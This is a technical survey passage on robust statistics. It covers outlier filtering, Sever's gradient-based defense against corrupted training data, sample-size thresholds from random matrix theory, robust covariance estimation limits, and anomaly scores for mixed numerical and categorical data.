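The results were different on a public dataset of internet advertisements, where Dong and colleagues did no whitening. The AUROC was 85.5% for nearest-neighbor distance, 72.3% for total distance, 62.6% for quantum entropy scoring and 53.9% for the top eigenvector. The outliers were far from their neighbors and easy to find individually, so looking for directions they shared gave no advantage.

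Whitening also helped the method considerably in the other tests. For the words and photographs, Dong and colleagues estimated the clean covariance from separate clean data, such as another section of the same novel. Someone who suspects an entire training set may have no separate clean data.

### Filtering gradients with Sever

People who train a model usually care more about its parameters than about the mean of the data. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) therefore applies the filter to the training examples' gradients. An example's gradient is a vector that describes how its loss, a measure of the model's error, changes with each parameter. Training lowers the average loss and stops roughly where the average gradient is zero. Outliers can move that stopping point only by shifting the average gradient, so protecting the model becomes a problem of robust mean estimation.

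Sever works as follows:

1. Train the model as usual.
2. Compute every example's gradient at the trained parameters and subtract the average.
3. Find the top eigenvector of the gradients' covariance matrix, and score each example by its squared deviation along it.
4. Remove examples with high scores and retrain. Stop when the filter removes nothing.

In linear regression with inputs x, target y and parameters w, an example's gradient is x(w·x − y). An example therefore scores high only if the model fits it badly and its input points in a direction shared by other badly fitted examples.

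Suppose the clean gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction, at every setting of the parameters. With enough data, Sever then returns parameters at which the average clean gradient has norm at most of order σ√ε, a bound that does not depend on the dimension. If the loss is convex, this implies that the loss is near its minimum. For a neural network, it implies only that small changes to the parameters would not reduce the loss much, and the parameters may still be a poor solution.

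Diakonikolas and colleagues tested a simplified version of Sever that removes a fixed share of the examples in each round. They compared it with defenses that remove examples with distant inputs, large losses or large gradients. In one test, they used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalizes large parameters, to predict the activity of drug molecules from 410 variables. They designed outliers that push the model toward predicting zero for every molecule. With 10% outliers, Sever's mean squared error was 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the other methods and 1.23 on clean data. Most of the other defenses did worse than no defense because they mostly removed good examples.

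The other real-data test trained a linear spam classifier on 4,137 Enron emails, with 5,116 variables per email. On clean data, its error rate was 3%. With 1% outliers, Sever's error rate was 7.34% under the most damaging attack, while the other methods' error rates ranged from 13.43% to 20.48%.

With 3% outliers, Sever's worst error rose to 13.53%. Its error was at most 7% in 42 of 48 attacks but much higher in the other six. In those six, the first trained model classified some of the outliers correctly. The classifier's loss gives such examples a gradient of zero, so Sever could not detect them. After Sever removed other outliers and retrained the model, the new model misclassified these remaining ones, and they began to distort it. Two rounds of filtering were too few to remove them, but a third reduced the error to 7.4% or less in all six attacks.

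These 2018 experiments used small linear models. Diakonikolas and colleagues helped every defense by using the true contamination fraction to decide how many examples to remove, and by tuning the models on uncorrupted data. A defender would have to guess the fraction, and guessing too low would leave outliers in place.

Sever also assumes that clean gradients don't vary much more in some directions than in others. Diakonikolas and colleagues point out that real data often have a few directions of large variance and many of small variance. The filter can remove clean examples because they lie along a direction with naturally large variance, and miss outliers in a direction with less variance.

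## How much data do robust spectral methods need?

The outliers in the spectral filter examples were easy to see because the data had 100 points per variable. With fewer points per variable, the eigenvalues of clean data spread more widely, as the Marchenko–Pastur law describes, and eventually hide the outliers.

Random matrix theory locates the point where this happens. Suppose the analyst knows the clean covariance and has whitened the data, so the true variance is 1 in every direction except one, where outliers raise it to 1 + θ. The extra variance θ is a spike. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, proved where the top eigenvalue of the sample covariance ends up when n and d are both large:

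- If θ is at most √(d/n), the top eigenvalue is (1 + √(d/n))², the same as in clean data.
- If θ is greater than √(d/n), the top eigenvalue separates from the others and is (1 + θ)(1 + d/(nθ)).

The formula was tested on simulated data with 1,000 variables and 2,000 points, where the true variance was 3 in one direction and 4 in another. The formula gives sample eigenvalues of 3.75 and 4.67, and the simulation gave 3.78 and 4.59.

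Baik, Ben Arous and Péché had found this abrupt change earlier for complex-valued data, in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*. Mathematicians call it the BBP transition after them. It matters only when d is a sizeable fraction of n. Sakuma and Valeau (2026) note in *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model with Haar-rotated spikes* that if d/n shrinks to zero, every spike of fixed size eventually becomes visible.

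For outliers that share a shift of s standard deviations, θ is ε(1 − ε)s². The table applies the formulas to a shift of 5 with 1,000 variables:

| Outliers | Points | True variance along the shift | Top eigenvalue, clean data | Top eigenvalue, contaminated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100,000 | 2.19 | 1.21 | 2.21 |
| 5% | 10,000 | 2.19 | 1.73 | 2.37 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 2.19 | 4.00 | 4.03 |
| 5% | 500 | 2.19 | 5.83 | 5.83 |
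| 1% | 100,000 | 1.25 | 1.21 | 1.30 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 1.25 | 1.73 | 1.73 |

With 10,000 points, 5% contamination is clearly visible. With 1,000 points it is only just above the threshold, and the excess of 0.03 is about as large as the random variation of the top eigenvalue in clean data of that size. The number of outliers also varies in Huber's model, and about 11% of the time a sample of 1,000 would contain 41 or fewer instead of the expected 50, which puts the spike below the threshold. Even when the eigenvalue does separate, its eigenvector is a poor estimate of the shift's direction at this sample size, about 67 degrees off compared with 22 degrees for 10,000 points.

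Solving for n, the top eigenvalue reveals the outliers only if

n > d / (ε(1 − ε)s²)².

With 1,000 variables and a shift of 5, robust spectral methods need about 710 points at 5% contamination and 16,300 at 1%. Halving the contamination fraction roughly quadruples the number of points needed, and halving the shift multiplies it by 16.

### How much harm hidden outliers can do

Outliers too weak to show up in the top eigenvalue also do limited damage to the mean. They shift it by δ = εs and produce a spike of roughly δ²/ε, so they stay hidden only if δ² is below about ε√(d/n). When n is less than d/ε², ε is smaller than √(d/n), so hidden outliers must shift the mean by less than √(d/n), its typical sampling error. In the last row of the table, the shift is 0.05 and the sampling error is about 0.32. These outliers could still distort a trained model.

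Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2018) proved in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* that the same number of points, about d/ε² up to logarithmic factors, is enough for the filter to reach its error of order ε√log(1/ε) when the covariance is known. At that sample size, the sampling error has fallen to ε. With 1,000 variables and 5% contamination, this is about 400,000 points. If the analyst knows only that the clean variance is bounded, about d/ε points are enough, or 20,000 in this example, but the achievable error is larger, at √ε.

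### Tests that use more than the top eigenvalue

The threshold applies only to the top eigenvalue, and other tests can find some signal below it. An analyst who also knows the clean mean can test whether the sample mean is too far from it. With 5% outliers, 1,000 points and a false-positive rate of 5%, that test has a power of about 40%. With 500 points, where the top eigenvalue gives no signal, its power is 17%.

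The smaller eigenvalues also contain some information. Onatski, Moreira and Hallin (2013), in *Asymptotic power of sphericity tests for high-dimensional data*, studied Gaussian data with a spike below the threshold, when the overall noise level is unknown. A test based on the largest eigenvalue then has power equal to its false-positive rate, so it does no better than flagging datasets at random. A test that uses all the eigenvalues does better, because a hidden spike slightly changes their overall distribution. For a false-positive rate α, the highest possible power of an eigenvalue test is

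1 − Φ(z − √(−½(ln(1 − r) + r))), where r = nθ²/d.

Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function and z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. Earlier authors had described the threshold as a fundamental limit on detection. Onatski and colleagues call that view overly pessimistic, but power below the threshold is low in practice. At a 5% false-positive rate, the maximum power is 13% for a spike of the size in the table's fourth row and 11% for one of the size in its last row. It is only 38% for a spike half a percent below the threshold.

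*Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA I* (2018) proves that, in a closely related model of a signal hidden in a noisy matrix, no test using only the eigenvalues can reliably detect a spike below the threshold. A test that uses the full matrix can if the hidden direction has a special structure. For example, an exhaustive search can succeed somewhat below the threshold when only about 5% of the direction's coordinates are nonzero. An earlier version, *Optimality and Sub-optimality of PCA for Spiked Random Matrices and Synchronization* (2016), gives a similar result for sample covariance matrices when the variance in the hidden direction is too small instead of too large and the direction's coordinates all have the same size. But these searches take too long to be practical in high dimensions.

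### When natural variation can hide the outliers

All of this assumes that the analyst knows the clean covariance. Without it, a variance of 2.19 in some direction could mean that 5% of the points are outliers, or that clean data naturally vary that much. Sakuma and Valeau discuss one natural cause, batch effects, in which an unplanned measurement condition shared by all the observations adds variance in an unpredictable direction. This produces a spike even when there are no outliers.

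Real spread and outliers can still differ in the shape of the distribution. If the clean data are Gaussian, the average fourth power of the deviations in any direction is three times the squared variance. With 5% outliers shifted by 5, it is 7.4 times the squared variance, because a few distant points contribute much more to the fourth power than to the square.

In general, the argument used for the mean also applies to squared deviations. To raise the variance in some direction by δ, a share ε of outliers must have squared deviations larger by about δ/ε on average. This adds at least about δ²/ε to the variance of the squared deviations. Robust covariance estimators can therefore use fourth moments to detect outliers, just as robust mean estimators use the variance.

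The covariance filter from 2016, as Diakonikolas and colleagues set it out in 2018, works as follows for data with mean zero:

1. Compute the covariance matrix of the remaining points, and remove any point whose Mahalanobis distance is too large for clean data.
2. Whiten the points using that matrix.
3. For each point, multiply every pair of whitened coordinates, including each coordinate with itself. This gives d² products per point.
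4. Find the weighted sum of these products whose variance most exceeds what Gaussian data would give.
5. If the excess is small, return the covariance matrix. Otherwise, remove the points for which the weighted sum is extreme and go back to step 1.

This filter can find outliers that are too close to the center as well as too far from it, because the squared distance from the mean is one of the weighted sums it can test. With 100 variables, the squared distance of clean points averages 100, with a standard deviation of about 14. A point placed exactly at the mean has a squared distance of zero, which is seven standard deviations too low. The minimum covariance determinant failed on concentrated outliers like this.

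The method depends on the clean data being close to Gaussian, because the covariance then approximately determines the fourth moments. Heavy-tailed clean data would also have a ratio above three, so the filter would start removing clean points.

### The cost of estimating the whole matrix

For Gaussian data, the filter returns an estimate Σ̂ for which

‖Σ^(−1/2) Σ̂ Σ^(−1/2) − I‖ is at most of order ε·log(1/ε).

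The norm is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. If Σ̂ were exact, the matrix inside the norm would be zero. The bound doesn't depend on the dimension and is about 0.15 at ε = 5%, leaving out the constant. The unavoidable error is of order ε.

Reaching this accuracy takes about d²/ε² points, again up to logarithmic factors. Clean data require a number of the same order, because the matrix has about d²/2 separate entries and their sampling errors add up to a Frobenius error of about d/√n, which falls to ε when n is d²/ε². With 1,000 variables and 5% contamination, this is about 400 million points, a thousand times as many as for the mean. Even a rough estimate of the whole matrix, with a fixed error of around 1, takes on the order of a million points.

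Computing time is also a problem. Cheng, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2019), in *Faster Algorithms for High-Dimensional Robust Covariance Estimation*, treat covariance estimation as robust estimation of the mean of the d² products of pairs of coordinates. The best methods for the mean need to know how much these products vary, which for Gaussian data depends on the unknown covariance. They therefore start with a matrix that is certainly larger than the covariance, whiten the data with it, estimate the covariance of the whitened data, and use the result to get a tighter upper bound. After a few repetitions, the whitened clean data are nearly standard Gaussian, so the variances of the products are known almost exactly.

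For a fixed contamination fraction, their algorithm's running time grows as d^3.26, while the original filter's grows as d^5. If d doubles, the first takes about 10 times as long and the second 32 times. 3.26 is also the best known exponent for computing an ordinary covariance matrix from d^2 points, so there may be little room for improvement. Achieving this exponent requires matrix multiplication methods that are fast in theory but that ordinary software doesn't use.

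### The first experiments

Diakonikolas and colleagues also tested the filters on a laptop in 2017 and 2018, before anyone had compared robust estimators of this kind in high dimensions. A direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm had removed no outliers in many realistic cases because its thresholds were too conservative. They therefore added a search for a threshold that would remove roughly a fraction ε of the points. This meant the method was given the true contamination fraction, as it was in the tests of Sever.

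The experiments on the mean used 100 to 400 variables, 10% outliers and 1,000 points per variable. The outliers were chosen so that no check of individual points would obviously catch them. In most coordinates they averaged 0.75 below the clean mean, enough to move the ordinary mean a distance of about 0.75 with 100 variables and 1.5 with 400. The errors of the ordinary mean, the geometric median, a random-subset method and simple pruning all grew with the dimension. The filter had the lowest error, almost the same as that of the mean of the clean points alone, and the method of Lai, Rao and Vempala had the second lowest.

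The covariance experiments stopped at 100 variables and 20,000 points because the fourth moments took too much memory. The outliers were all at the origin in one test and had a large variance in a different direction from the clean data in another. The filter added about 0.0001 to the sampling error, while Lai, Rao and Vempala's method added between 0.1 and 2. The theory would require about four million points for 100 variables, so the filter needed far less data here than its guarantee suggests. But the tests covered only two kinds of outlier, and the guarantee has to hold for the worst kind.

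The last experiment used genetic data from 1,387 Europeans. An earlier study had found that plotting people by the top two principal components of such data produces a pattern resembling a map of Europe. Diakonikolas and colleagues took a 20-variable version of the data, rotated it at random and added outliers. Ordinary principal components and simple pruning no longer produced the map. Filtering made the map recognizable again. Of the other methods, only Lai, Rao and Vempala's recovered it, with somewhat more distortion.

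The filter also removed genuine people, particularly from Eastern Europe and Turkey. The dataset had only four people from Turkey, so they looked like outliers in a mostly Western European sample. The test had no correct answer to measure against, and the maps were compared by eye. It used 20 variables and more than a thousand points, so it provides little evidence about datasets with thousands of variables.

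### Testing can cost as much as estimating

An analyst may want only a yes-or-no answer, such as whether the clean data have the expected covariance. When no data are corrupted, about d points are enough to tell whether a Gaussian's covariance is the identity or differs from it by at least 1/2 in Frobenius norm, while estimating the covariance takes about d² points.

Contamination removes this advantage. Diakonikolas and Kane (2021) proved in *The Sample Complexity of Robust Covariance Testing* that any such test, however much computing time it uses, needs on the order of d² points if even a small fixed share of the data may be outliers. With 1,000 variables, the requirement rises from about a thousand points to about a million.

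The proof constructs a dataset that is hard to recognize. Let A be a symmetric matrix with zeros on the diagonal and small random numbers elsewhere, each of order 1/d. Then 90% of the points come from a Gaussian with covariance I + A, and the other 10% from a Gaussian with covariance I − 9A. The overall covariance is

0.9(I + A) + 0.1(I − 9A) = I.

The outliers exactly cancel the clean data's departure from the identity, so the covariance of the whole dataset equals the identity. With 1,000 variables, each entry of A is only about 0.001, but across nearly half a million pairs of variables, these entries put the clean covariance at a Frobenius distance of about 1 from the identity. The mixture differs from a standard Gaussian in its fourth moments, but the difference is spread over so many combinations of variables that no test can detect it reliably with far fewer than d² points.

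The same proof also shows that no test can reliably distinguish this contaminated mixture from a clean standard Gaussian with far fewer than d² points. The problem would be much easier for an analyst who knew A and could use it to whiten the data.

Contamination also increases the data needed to test a mean, though by less. With clean data of known covariance, it takes about √d points to tell whether the mean is zero or some fixed distance away. *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) proved that contamination can raise this to order d, because outliers on the opposite side of zero from the true mean can cancel the shift.

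How much the contamination costs depends on the size α of the shift. Against an adversary who sees the sample, Canonne and colleagues give a test that runs in quadratic time and needs about

max(√d/α², dε²/α⁴)

points, up to logarithmic factors. The first term is the cost with clean data. With 1,000 variables, 5% contamination and a shift of 0.5, the first term is larger, at about 130 points, so the contamination costs nothing extra. For a shift of 0.2, the terms are about 800 and 1,600, and contamination doubles the requirement.

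### Limits on fast algorithms

Estimating a covariance to a given Frobenius error takes d² points whatever the method. Outlier detection may need less, since checking whether the variance is inflated in some direction only requires knowing the variance in every direction to within, say, 10%. This is a bound on the spectral norm of the error, which is the largest error in any single direction, and about d points are enough if the data are clean. Some robust estimators also achieve it with about d points, but they take exponential time. The known fast methods need about d² points if the contamination fraction is fixed.

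Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart give evidence that this gap is unavoidable. They consider statistical query algorithms, which have access to approximate averages over the data distribution but not to individual data points. For each query, the algorithm specifies a bounded function and receives its average with an error of up to a tolerance τ. Averaging the function over about 1/τ² sample points would give this accuracy. Most standard techniques can be written in this form, including spectral methods, moment methods and many kinds of local search.

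The lower bound comes from hiding the contamination in one unknown direction. In all perpendicular directions, the data are exactly standard Gaussian. Along the hidden direction, the clean data have a variance other than 1, and the adversary places outliers so that the first few moments match those of a standard Gaussian. A query aimed at a different direction then gets almost the same answer as it would for clean standard Gaussian data. A high-dimensional space has exponentially many nearly perpendicular directions, so trying them one by one takes exponentially many queries. Detecting the small difference in answers from another direction instead requires a more precise query, which takes about d² points.

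The same technique supports the claim that no fast algorithm can estimate a Gaussian mean to within order ε when the adversary can also delete points. It also supports a limit on estimating a mean with only k nonzero coordinates, where fast query algorithms need about k² points while an exponential-time robust method needs about k·log d.

These results are proofs about query algorithms, and only evidence about algorithms in general. An algorithm with direct access to the data can do things that no sequence of noisy averages can reproduce. The review *High-Dimensional Statistics* gives an example where the evidence was misleading. The task is to recover a signal from noisy four-way tables of numbers, with p entries along each side. Fast query algorithms need at least about p³ samples, but a spectral method that, unlike most, doesn't fit the query model succeeds with about p².

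Researchers therefore compare several kinds of evidence. They may show that low-degree polynomials of the data can't solve the problem, or that a powerful family of convex relaxations called sum-of-squares can't. They may also prove that a fast solution would give a fast solution to another problem that most experts believe is hard. According to the review, these approaches sometimes disagree, and each has weaknesses. For the problem of finding a hidden non-Gaussian direction, low-degree polynomials, sum-of-squares and statistical queries all lead to the same conclusion, so a fast method that needs much less data is unlikely, though still possible.

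### Cheaper estimates when outliers are rare

The evidence that about d² points are needed applies when the contamination fraction ε stays fixed as the dimension d grows. *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (Duchi, Haque and Kuditipudi, 2025) gives a fast estimator that needs only about d points, up to logarithmic factors, when ε is below about 1/√d. Earlier fast methods needed about εd² points.

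The estimator compares points in pairs. Outliers that substantially distort the whitened variance in some direction must lie about 1/√ε from the center along that direction. If two of them lie on the same side, their inner product (the sum of the products of their coordinates) is about 1/ε. The inner product of two clean points is typically around √d in size, so the outlying pairs stand out when 1/ε is greater than √d.

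The algorithm collects the points that belong to suspicious pairs and finds the direction in which they contribute the most variance. It then removes some of them at random, with those farthest out most likely to be removed, and repeats until the remaining suspicious points contribute little variance in any direction.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the limit on the contamination rate ε is 1/√d, or about 3% with 1,000 variables and 2% with 2,000. With 1,000 variables, the pairs are therefore distinguishable at 1% contamination but not at 5%. Duchi and colleagues state that their estimator "fails catastrophically" above the limit, so an analyst who doesn't know ε can't safely rely on it.

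The guarantee is also loose, since it only puts the estimated variance within 50% of the truth in every direction. At 1% contamination, outliers that share a shift of 5 standard deviations raise the variance by only 25%, so an estimate that included all of them would still meet the guarantee. Including them would violate it only if the shift exceeded about 7 standard deviations. The estimator is therefore better suited to rough whitening than to finding moderate outliers. A competing method based on sum-of-squares needs a similar amount of data, but its running time grows as a much larger power of the dimension.

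### Using known structure

An analyst who already knows something about the covariance matrix has less to estimate. In *Statistical Guarantees for Covariance Estimation with Adversarial Corruption under Constraints*, Ozminkowski, Jiang and Neykov (2026) assume that the matrix belongs to a known set, such as matrices in which most covariances are near zero. For Gaussian data with a corrupted fraction ε below 1/32, they find the best possible Frobenius error up to a logarithmic factor in ε. This error depends on the larger of two terms, one of order ε from the corruption and one from sampling noise.

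The noise term depends on how many clearly different matrices the set contains near any given one. With no restrictions, the logarithm of that number is about d², which gives an error of d/√n. If k free numbers describe the matrix, the logarithm is of order k and the error is about √(k/n). For 1,000 variables, describing the matrix with 2,000 free numbers instead of 500,500 would cut the sampling error by a factor of about 16.

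If the mean is unknown, Ozminkowski and colleagues group the points into pairs and subtract one point from the other, which cancels the mean. This halves the sample size. It can also double the fraction of contaminated points, so the limit on contamination in the original data drops from 1/32 to 1/64.

Their procedure builds a tree of candidate matrices, with finer distinctions at each level, and runs a tournament of pairwise tests to choose a path down it. The number of candidates can grow exponentially with the complexity of the set, so the result establishes how much data is necessary but doesn't provide a practical algorithm.

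### An adversary who can only hide points

Weakening the adversary doesn't always make fast estimation possible. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026), in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*, study an adversary that can make genuine points go missing but can't add false ones. The probability that a point goes missing may depend on its value but can't exceed ε. For example, the adversary couldn't delete all the tallest people from a dataset, because their chance of going missing would be 100%. The clean data are Gaussian with a known covariance, and the task is to estimate the mean to within a distance δ.

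Given enough data, the analyst can make the error δ as small as they like, even if more than half the points go missing. In Huber's model, the error can't fall below order ε. Missing data allows smaller errors because two Gaussians whose means differ by δ have nearly the same density only near the center. An adversary who hides a few points can make one look like the other there, but not in the tails beyond about ε/δ standard deviations. To reach an error of ε/3, the analyst has to look about three standard deviations out.

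In one dimension, the number of points this takes grows exponentially with (ε/δ)². In d dimensions, a method with unlimited computing time needs roughly that many plus the usual d/δ², because it can check the tails in every direction. Fast query algorithms need a number that grows like d raised to a power of order (ε/δ)², up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas also give an algorithm whose data requirement nearly matches this bound. The adversary adds nothing to the dataset, so the gap between fast methods and those with unlimited computing time doesn't depend on planted points.

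## What changes when the data mix numbers, counts and categories?

Most of the cutoffs and guarantees so far rely on the clean data being roughly Gaussian. Many real tables also contain counts, such as how many purchases a customer has made, and categories, such as how the customer paid. A covariance matrix needs numbers, so analysts have to convert the categories first, and how they do so can determine which records look corrupted.

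### How the coding changes the distance

Suppose 0.1% of a shop's customers pay in cash, and the rest divide equally between card and bank transfer. The simplest coding gives each method an integer. *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026) points out that this creates an artificial order among categories that usually have none. The squared Mahalanobis distance D² of a cash payment, computed from this variable alone, depends entirely on the coding:

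| Coding | D² of a cash payment |
|---|---|
| Card = 1, cash = 2, transfer = 3 | 0 |
| Card = 1, transfer = 2, cash = 3 | 8.9 |
| A separate yes/no column for each method | 999 |

The last row uses one-hot encoding, which replaces a variable with q categories by q indicator columns. Each record has a 1 in the column for its own category and a 0 in the others. This avoids the artificial order but adds many columns. If category a has probability p_a, its indicator has variance p_a(1 − p_a), and the covariance between the indicators of a and b is −p_a·p_b. The q indicators always add up to 1, so their sum has no variance and the covariance matrix has no inverse. Dropping any one of the q columns solves this, and the distances are the same whichever column the analyst drops.

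The contribution of a category with probability p to D² is then

1/p − 1,

which gives 999 for p = 0.001. In a dataset with 1,000 Gaussian variables, D² averages 1,000 and the 5% cutoff is 1,074.7, so a single cash payment would push practically any record over the cutoff. With 100 yes/no columns that each have a "yes" rate of 0.1%, about 9.5% of clean records contain at least one such value. Common categories have the opposite problem. A category with probability 0.5 contributes only 1, so if a clerk replaces a correct rare value with a common one, the error makes the record look more normal.

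Rare categories also make other outliers harder to detect. If one of the two values in a yes/no column appears in only 0.1% of rows, the column's contribution to D² has a variance of 997, compared with 2 for a Gaussian column. It therefore adds as much noise to D² as about 500 Gaussian columns.

In the extreme case, a category appears only once, and its indicator column puts the record at exactly (n − 1)²/n, the maximum distance within a sample, whatever the record's other values are. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), which compares ways of finding anomalies in accounting ledgers, shows how the choice of encoding can produce such columns. Its main encoding gives every currency, tax code, user and account an indicator column. For the contra account, the account on the other side of an entry, it uses only the logarithm of the account's frequency and indicators for the 20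 most frequent values. A new contra account therefore has no column of its own and is represented only by its frequency of one.

The MCD doesn't help here. If it uses 75% of the records, it can leave out every record in a category that makes up less than a quarter of the data. The category's indicator is then constant, so the determinant of the covariance matrix is zero. The MCD minimizes this determinant, so it will select such a subset.

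### Gower distance

One alternative is to compare records without a covariance matrix. Gower's distance, from 1971, averages a separate difference for each variable. *Statistical Jump Model for Mixed-Type Data with Missing Data Imputation* (2024) gives the usual form:

- for a numerical variable, the difference is |x − y| divided by the variable's range in the data;
- for a categorical variable, it is 0 if the two records match and 1 if they don't.

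A rare category can therefore add no more than any other mismatch. But categorical variables as a group get too much weight, because their differences always take the smallest or largest possible value (*Hybrid Density- and Partition-based Clustering Algorithm for Data with Mixed-type Variables*, 2019). In *Unbiased mixed variables distance* (2024), Van de Velden, Iodice D'Enza and colleagues found that with 500 records, a normally distributed variable contributes 0.19 to the distance on average and a strongly skewed one 0.09. A variable with two equally common categories contributes 0.5, and one with five contributes 0.8, about four times as much as the normal variable.

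Dividing by the range also lets a single outlier shrink all the other differences. Among the nine people in the first table, heights run from 156 to 184 cm, so the tallest and shortest differ by 1 after scaling. If someone types one height as 1,820 cm, that difference falls to 0.017.

Van de Velden and colleagues correct the imbalance by dividing each variable's difference by the average difference for that variable over all pairs of records, so that every variable contributes equally on average. The corrected distance still doesn't account for relationships between variables. In the nine-person table, person I's average Gower distance from the others is 0.45, lower than the averages for persons A, B, C and D. Height and weight have the same range in that table, and person I's value for each is ordinary on its own.

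One version of the corrected distance accounts for correlations among numerical variables by rotating them to their principal components and rescaling the components. Other versions use associations among categorical variables. Van de Velden and colleagues leave out relationships between the two types of variable, so none of these versions would detect a number that is inconsistent with a category.

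### Ordered categories as cut-up Gaussians

Analysts can still use covariance when categories have a natural order, such as low, medium and high. A latent-Gaussian model treats each ordered category as a range of an unobserved Gaussian variable. If 20% of guests rate a hotel low, 50% medium and 30% high, the cut points are at −0.84 and 0.52 standard deviations. The polychoric correlation of two ordered variables is the correlation between their latent Gaussian variables that best explains how often their categories occur together. The equivalent for one ordered variable and one continuous variable is the polyserial correlation.

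This greatly reduces the effect of rarity. A category with probability 0.001 at the end of a scale covers everything beyond 3.09 standard deviations, where the average value is 3.37, so it contributes about 11 to D² instead of 999.

Costa and Hennig (2026), in *A unified approach to outlier identification for mixed-type continuous/ordinal data*, build a version of the MCD on this model, called MCD-omix. It works as follows:

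1. Estimate the cut points of each ordered variable from the full dataset, and keep them fixed. Center each continuous variable at its median and divide it by a robust measure of spread.
2. Draw a small random set of records, compute distances from the continuous variables alone, and keep the h closest records.
3. Estimate all the correlations from those h records, using ordinary correlations for pairs of continuous variables. Because separate estimates may not form a valid covariance matrix, replace the result with the nearest valid one.
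4. Mix the matrix with the identity, choosing the weight by the same rule as the regularised MCD, but never above one half.
5. Estimate the unobserved values behind each record's categories, compute every record's distance, and again keep the h closest. Repeat from step 3.
6. As in FAST-MCD, use many random starts and keep the best subset.

Step 1 can use contaminated data for the cut points because any set of category frequencies fits a Gaussian with suitable cut points. Contamination therefore can't be detected from a single ordered variable alone. Fixing the cut points also avoids estimating them from a subset in which some categories may be missing. To make missing categories less likely, Costa and Hennig recommend that h be at least 75% of the data. The determinant may rise from one round to the next because the weight in step 4 changes, so the algorithm stores the best subset and stops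 after ten rounds without improvement.

Step 5 uses the record's other values as well as its category. Suppose someone records weight only as light, medium or heavy, with a third of people in each group. Person I is 1.2 standard deviations taller than average and light. Since tall people are usually heavier, the best estimate of person I's unobserved weight is near the top of the light range, at −0.63 standard deviations. This gives a D² of 8.5, lower than the 14.4 from the exact weight but still above the cutoff of 7.38. Giving every light person the group's average score, −1.09, would raise D² to 13.1, but it would also exaggerate the distance of tall people who only just count as light. Costa and Hennig found that such fixed scores can cause many false alarms in clean data.

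They tested the method on datasets of 500 records with four continuous variables and three ordered ones, which had two, three and four categories. They generated 100 datasets for each setting, with between 5% and 25% outliers. The cutoff was strict, with only a 1% chance that a clean dataset would contain any point beyond it. On clean data, the method flagged an average of 0.36 records per dataset at h = 75% and 0.09 at h = 90%. With contamination, the results depended on the kind of outlier:

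- When all the outliers shifted in the direction where clean data vary least, the method found every one.
- When they split into four groups that shifted in different directions, it found 96% to 99%.
- When they came from a heavy-tailed distribution around the same center, it found just over 90% at best and 74% at worst, with less than one false alarm per dataset.
- When their category contradicted their continuous values, detection dropped sharply once outliers made up 25% of the data.

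The shifts in these tests were very large. Before the data were cut into categories, the single group lay about 130 standard deviations from the center and the four groups between 13 and 26. The simulations also kept only outliers that would exceed the strict cutoff if the true parameters were known. The detection rates therefore measure how well the method finds obvious outliers that other outliers could mask, and give little evidence about moderate ones.

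Costa and Hennig also prove that if an adversary replaces fewer than n − h records, the method still flags any replaced record that is extreme enough. Such a record must have an extreme value in at least one continuous variable, because categories can change a distance only by a limited amount. The theorem therefore does not cover an adversary who changes only the categories.

The method flagged 98 of 4,614 London Airbnb listings, using seven continuous and nine ordered variables. The most extreme was a private room for two that cost almost 13,000 euros for two nights and had a cleanliness score of 7 out of 10. Others had the highest cleanliness score but the lowest guest satisfaction. The data had no labels to show how many of the 98 were errors.

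The model doesn't extend to unordered categories such as payment methods. A Gaussian describes dependence only through pairs of variables, but the indicators for three or more categories have a joint constraint that exactly one of them equals 1.

### The Mixed-data Influence score

*Moment-Based Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Mixed Data* (Ferrari and Nicolodi, 2026) proposes the Mixed-data Influence (MDI) score, which accepts unordered categories and hundreds of variables. The score compares a new record with a reference sample in four steps.

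1. **Describe each variable by its moments.** A continuous variable x becomes the pair x and x², with x³ added if the variable is skewed. A count in their simulations stays as it is. A variable with q categories becomes q − 1 indicators.
2. **Score each variable separately.** Compute the squared Mahalanobis distance of the record's moments from their averages in the reference sample, then subtract the number of moments. The result, Q, averages zero for clean records.
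3. **Combine the scores.** Estimate the correlations between the Q scores of different variables, and use the inverse of that correlation matrix to set the weights. Variables whose scores repeat the same information get less weight. If the scores of two variables have a correlation of 0.9 and a third is independent, each of the pair gets about half the weight of the third.
4. **Compare the total with a threshold.** Divide the weighted sum by its standard deviation in the reference sample, and flag the record if the result is above 1.645, which a standard normal variable exceeds 5% of the time.

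Ferrari and Nicolodi estimate the inverse in step 3 directly with the graphical lasso, which sets many of its entries to zero, because there may be more variables than records. They leave each reference record out when computing its scores, so that it isn't judged against averages calculated partly from it.

Including x² lets the score respond to changes in spread as well as in the mean. For a standard normal variable, Q equals (x⁴ − 3)/2, so a value at the mean scores −1.5 and a value three standard deviations away scores 39.

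For a category with probability p, Q is 1/p − q, so the MDI score still penalizes rare categories. In the payment example, a cash payment would score 997. With a small reference sample, the method may not be able to compute a score. A sample of 150 records has an 86% chance of containing no cash payments. If it contains none, the estimated variance of the cash indicator is zero and step 2 would divide by zero. The simulations don't test this case, because their categories have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

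### How the MDI score performs as variables are added

Ferrari and Nicolodi simulated reference samples of 150 records with 20 to 300 variables. In the balanced mix, a quarter of the variables were normal, a quarter skewed, a quarter counts and a quarter categorical, with correlations inside blocks of five. They tested one new record at a time and repeated each setting 1,000 times. The table shows how often the score exceeded the 5% threshold:

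| Change to the new record | 20 variables | 30 variables | 200 variables | 300 variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false-positive rate) | 3.2% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| All variables shift, total squared shift fixed | 72.8% | 59.8% | 8.1% | 7.8% |
| All variables shift, total shift grows as d^(1/6) | 95.6% | 93.7% | 81.3% | 75.6% |
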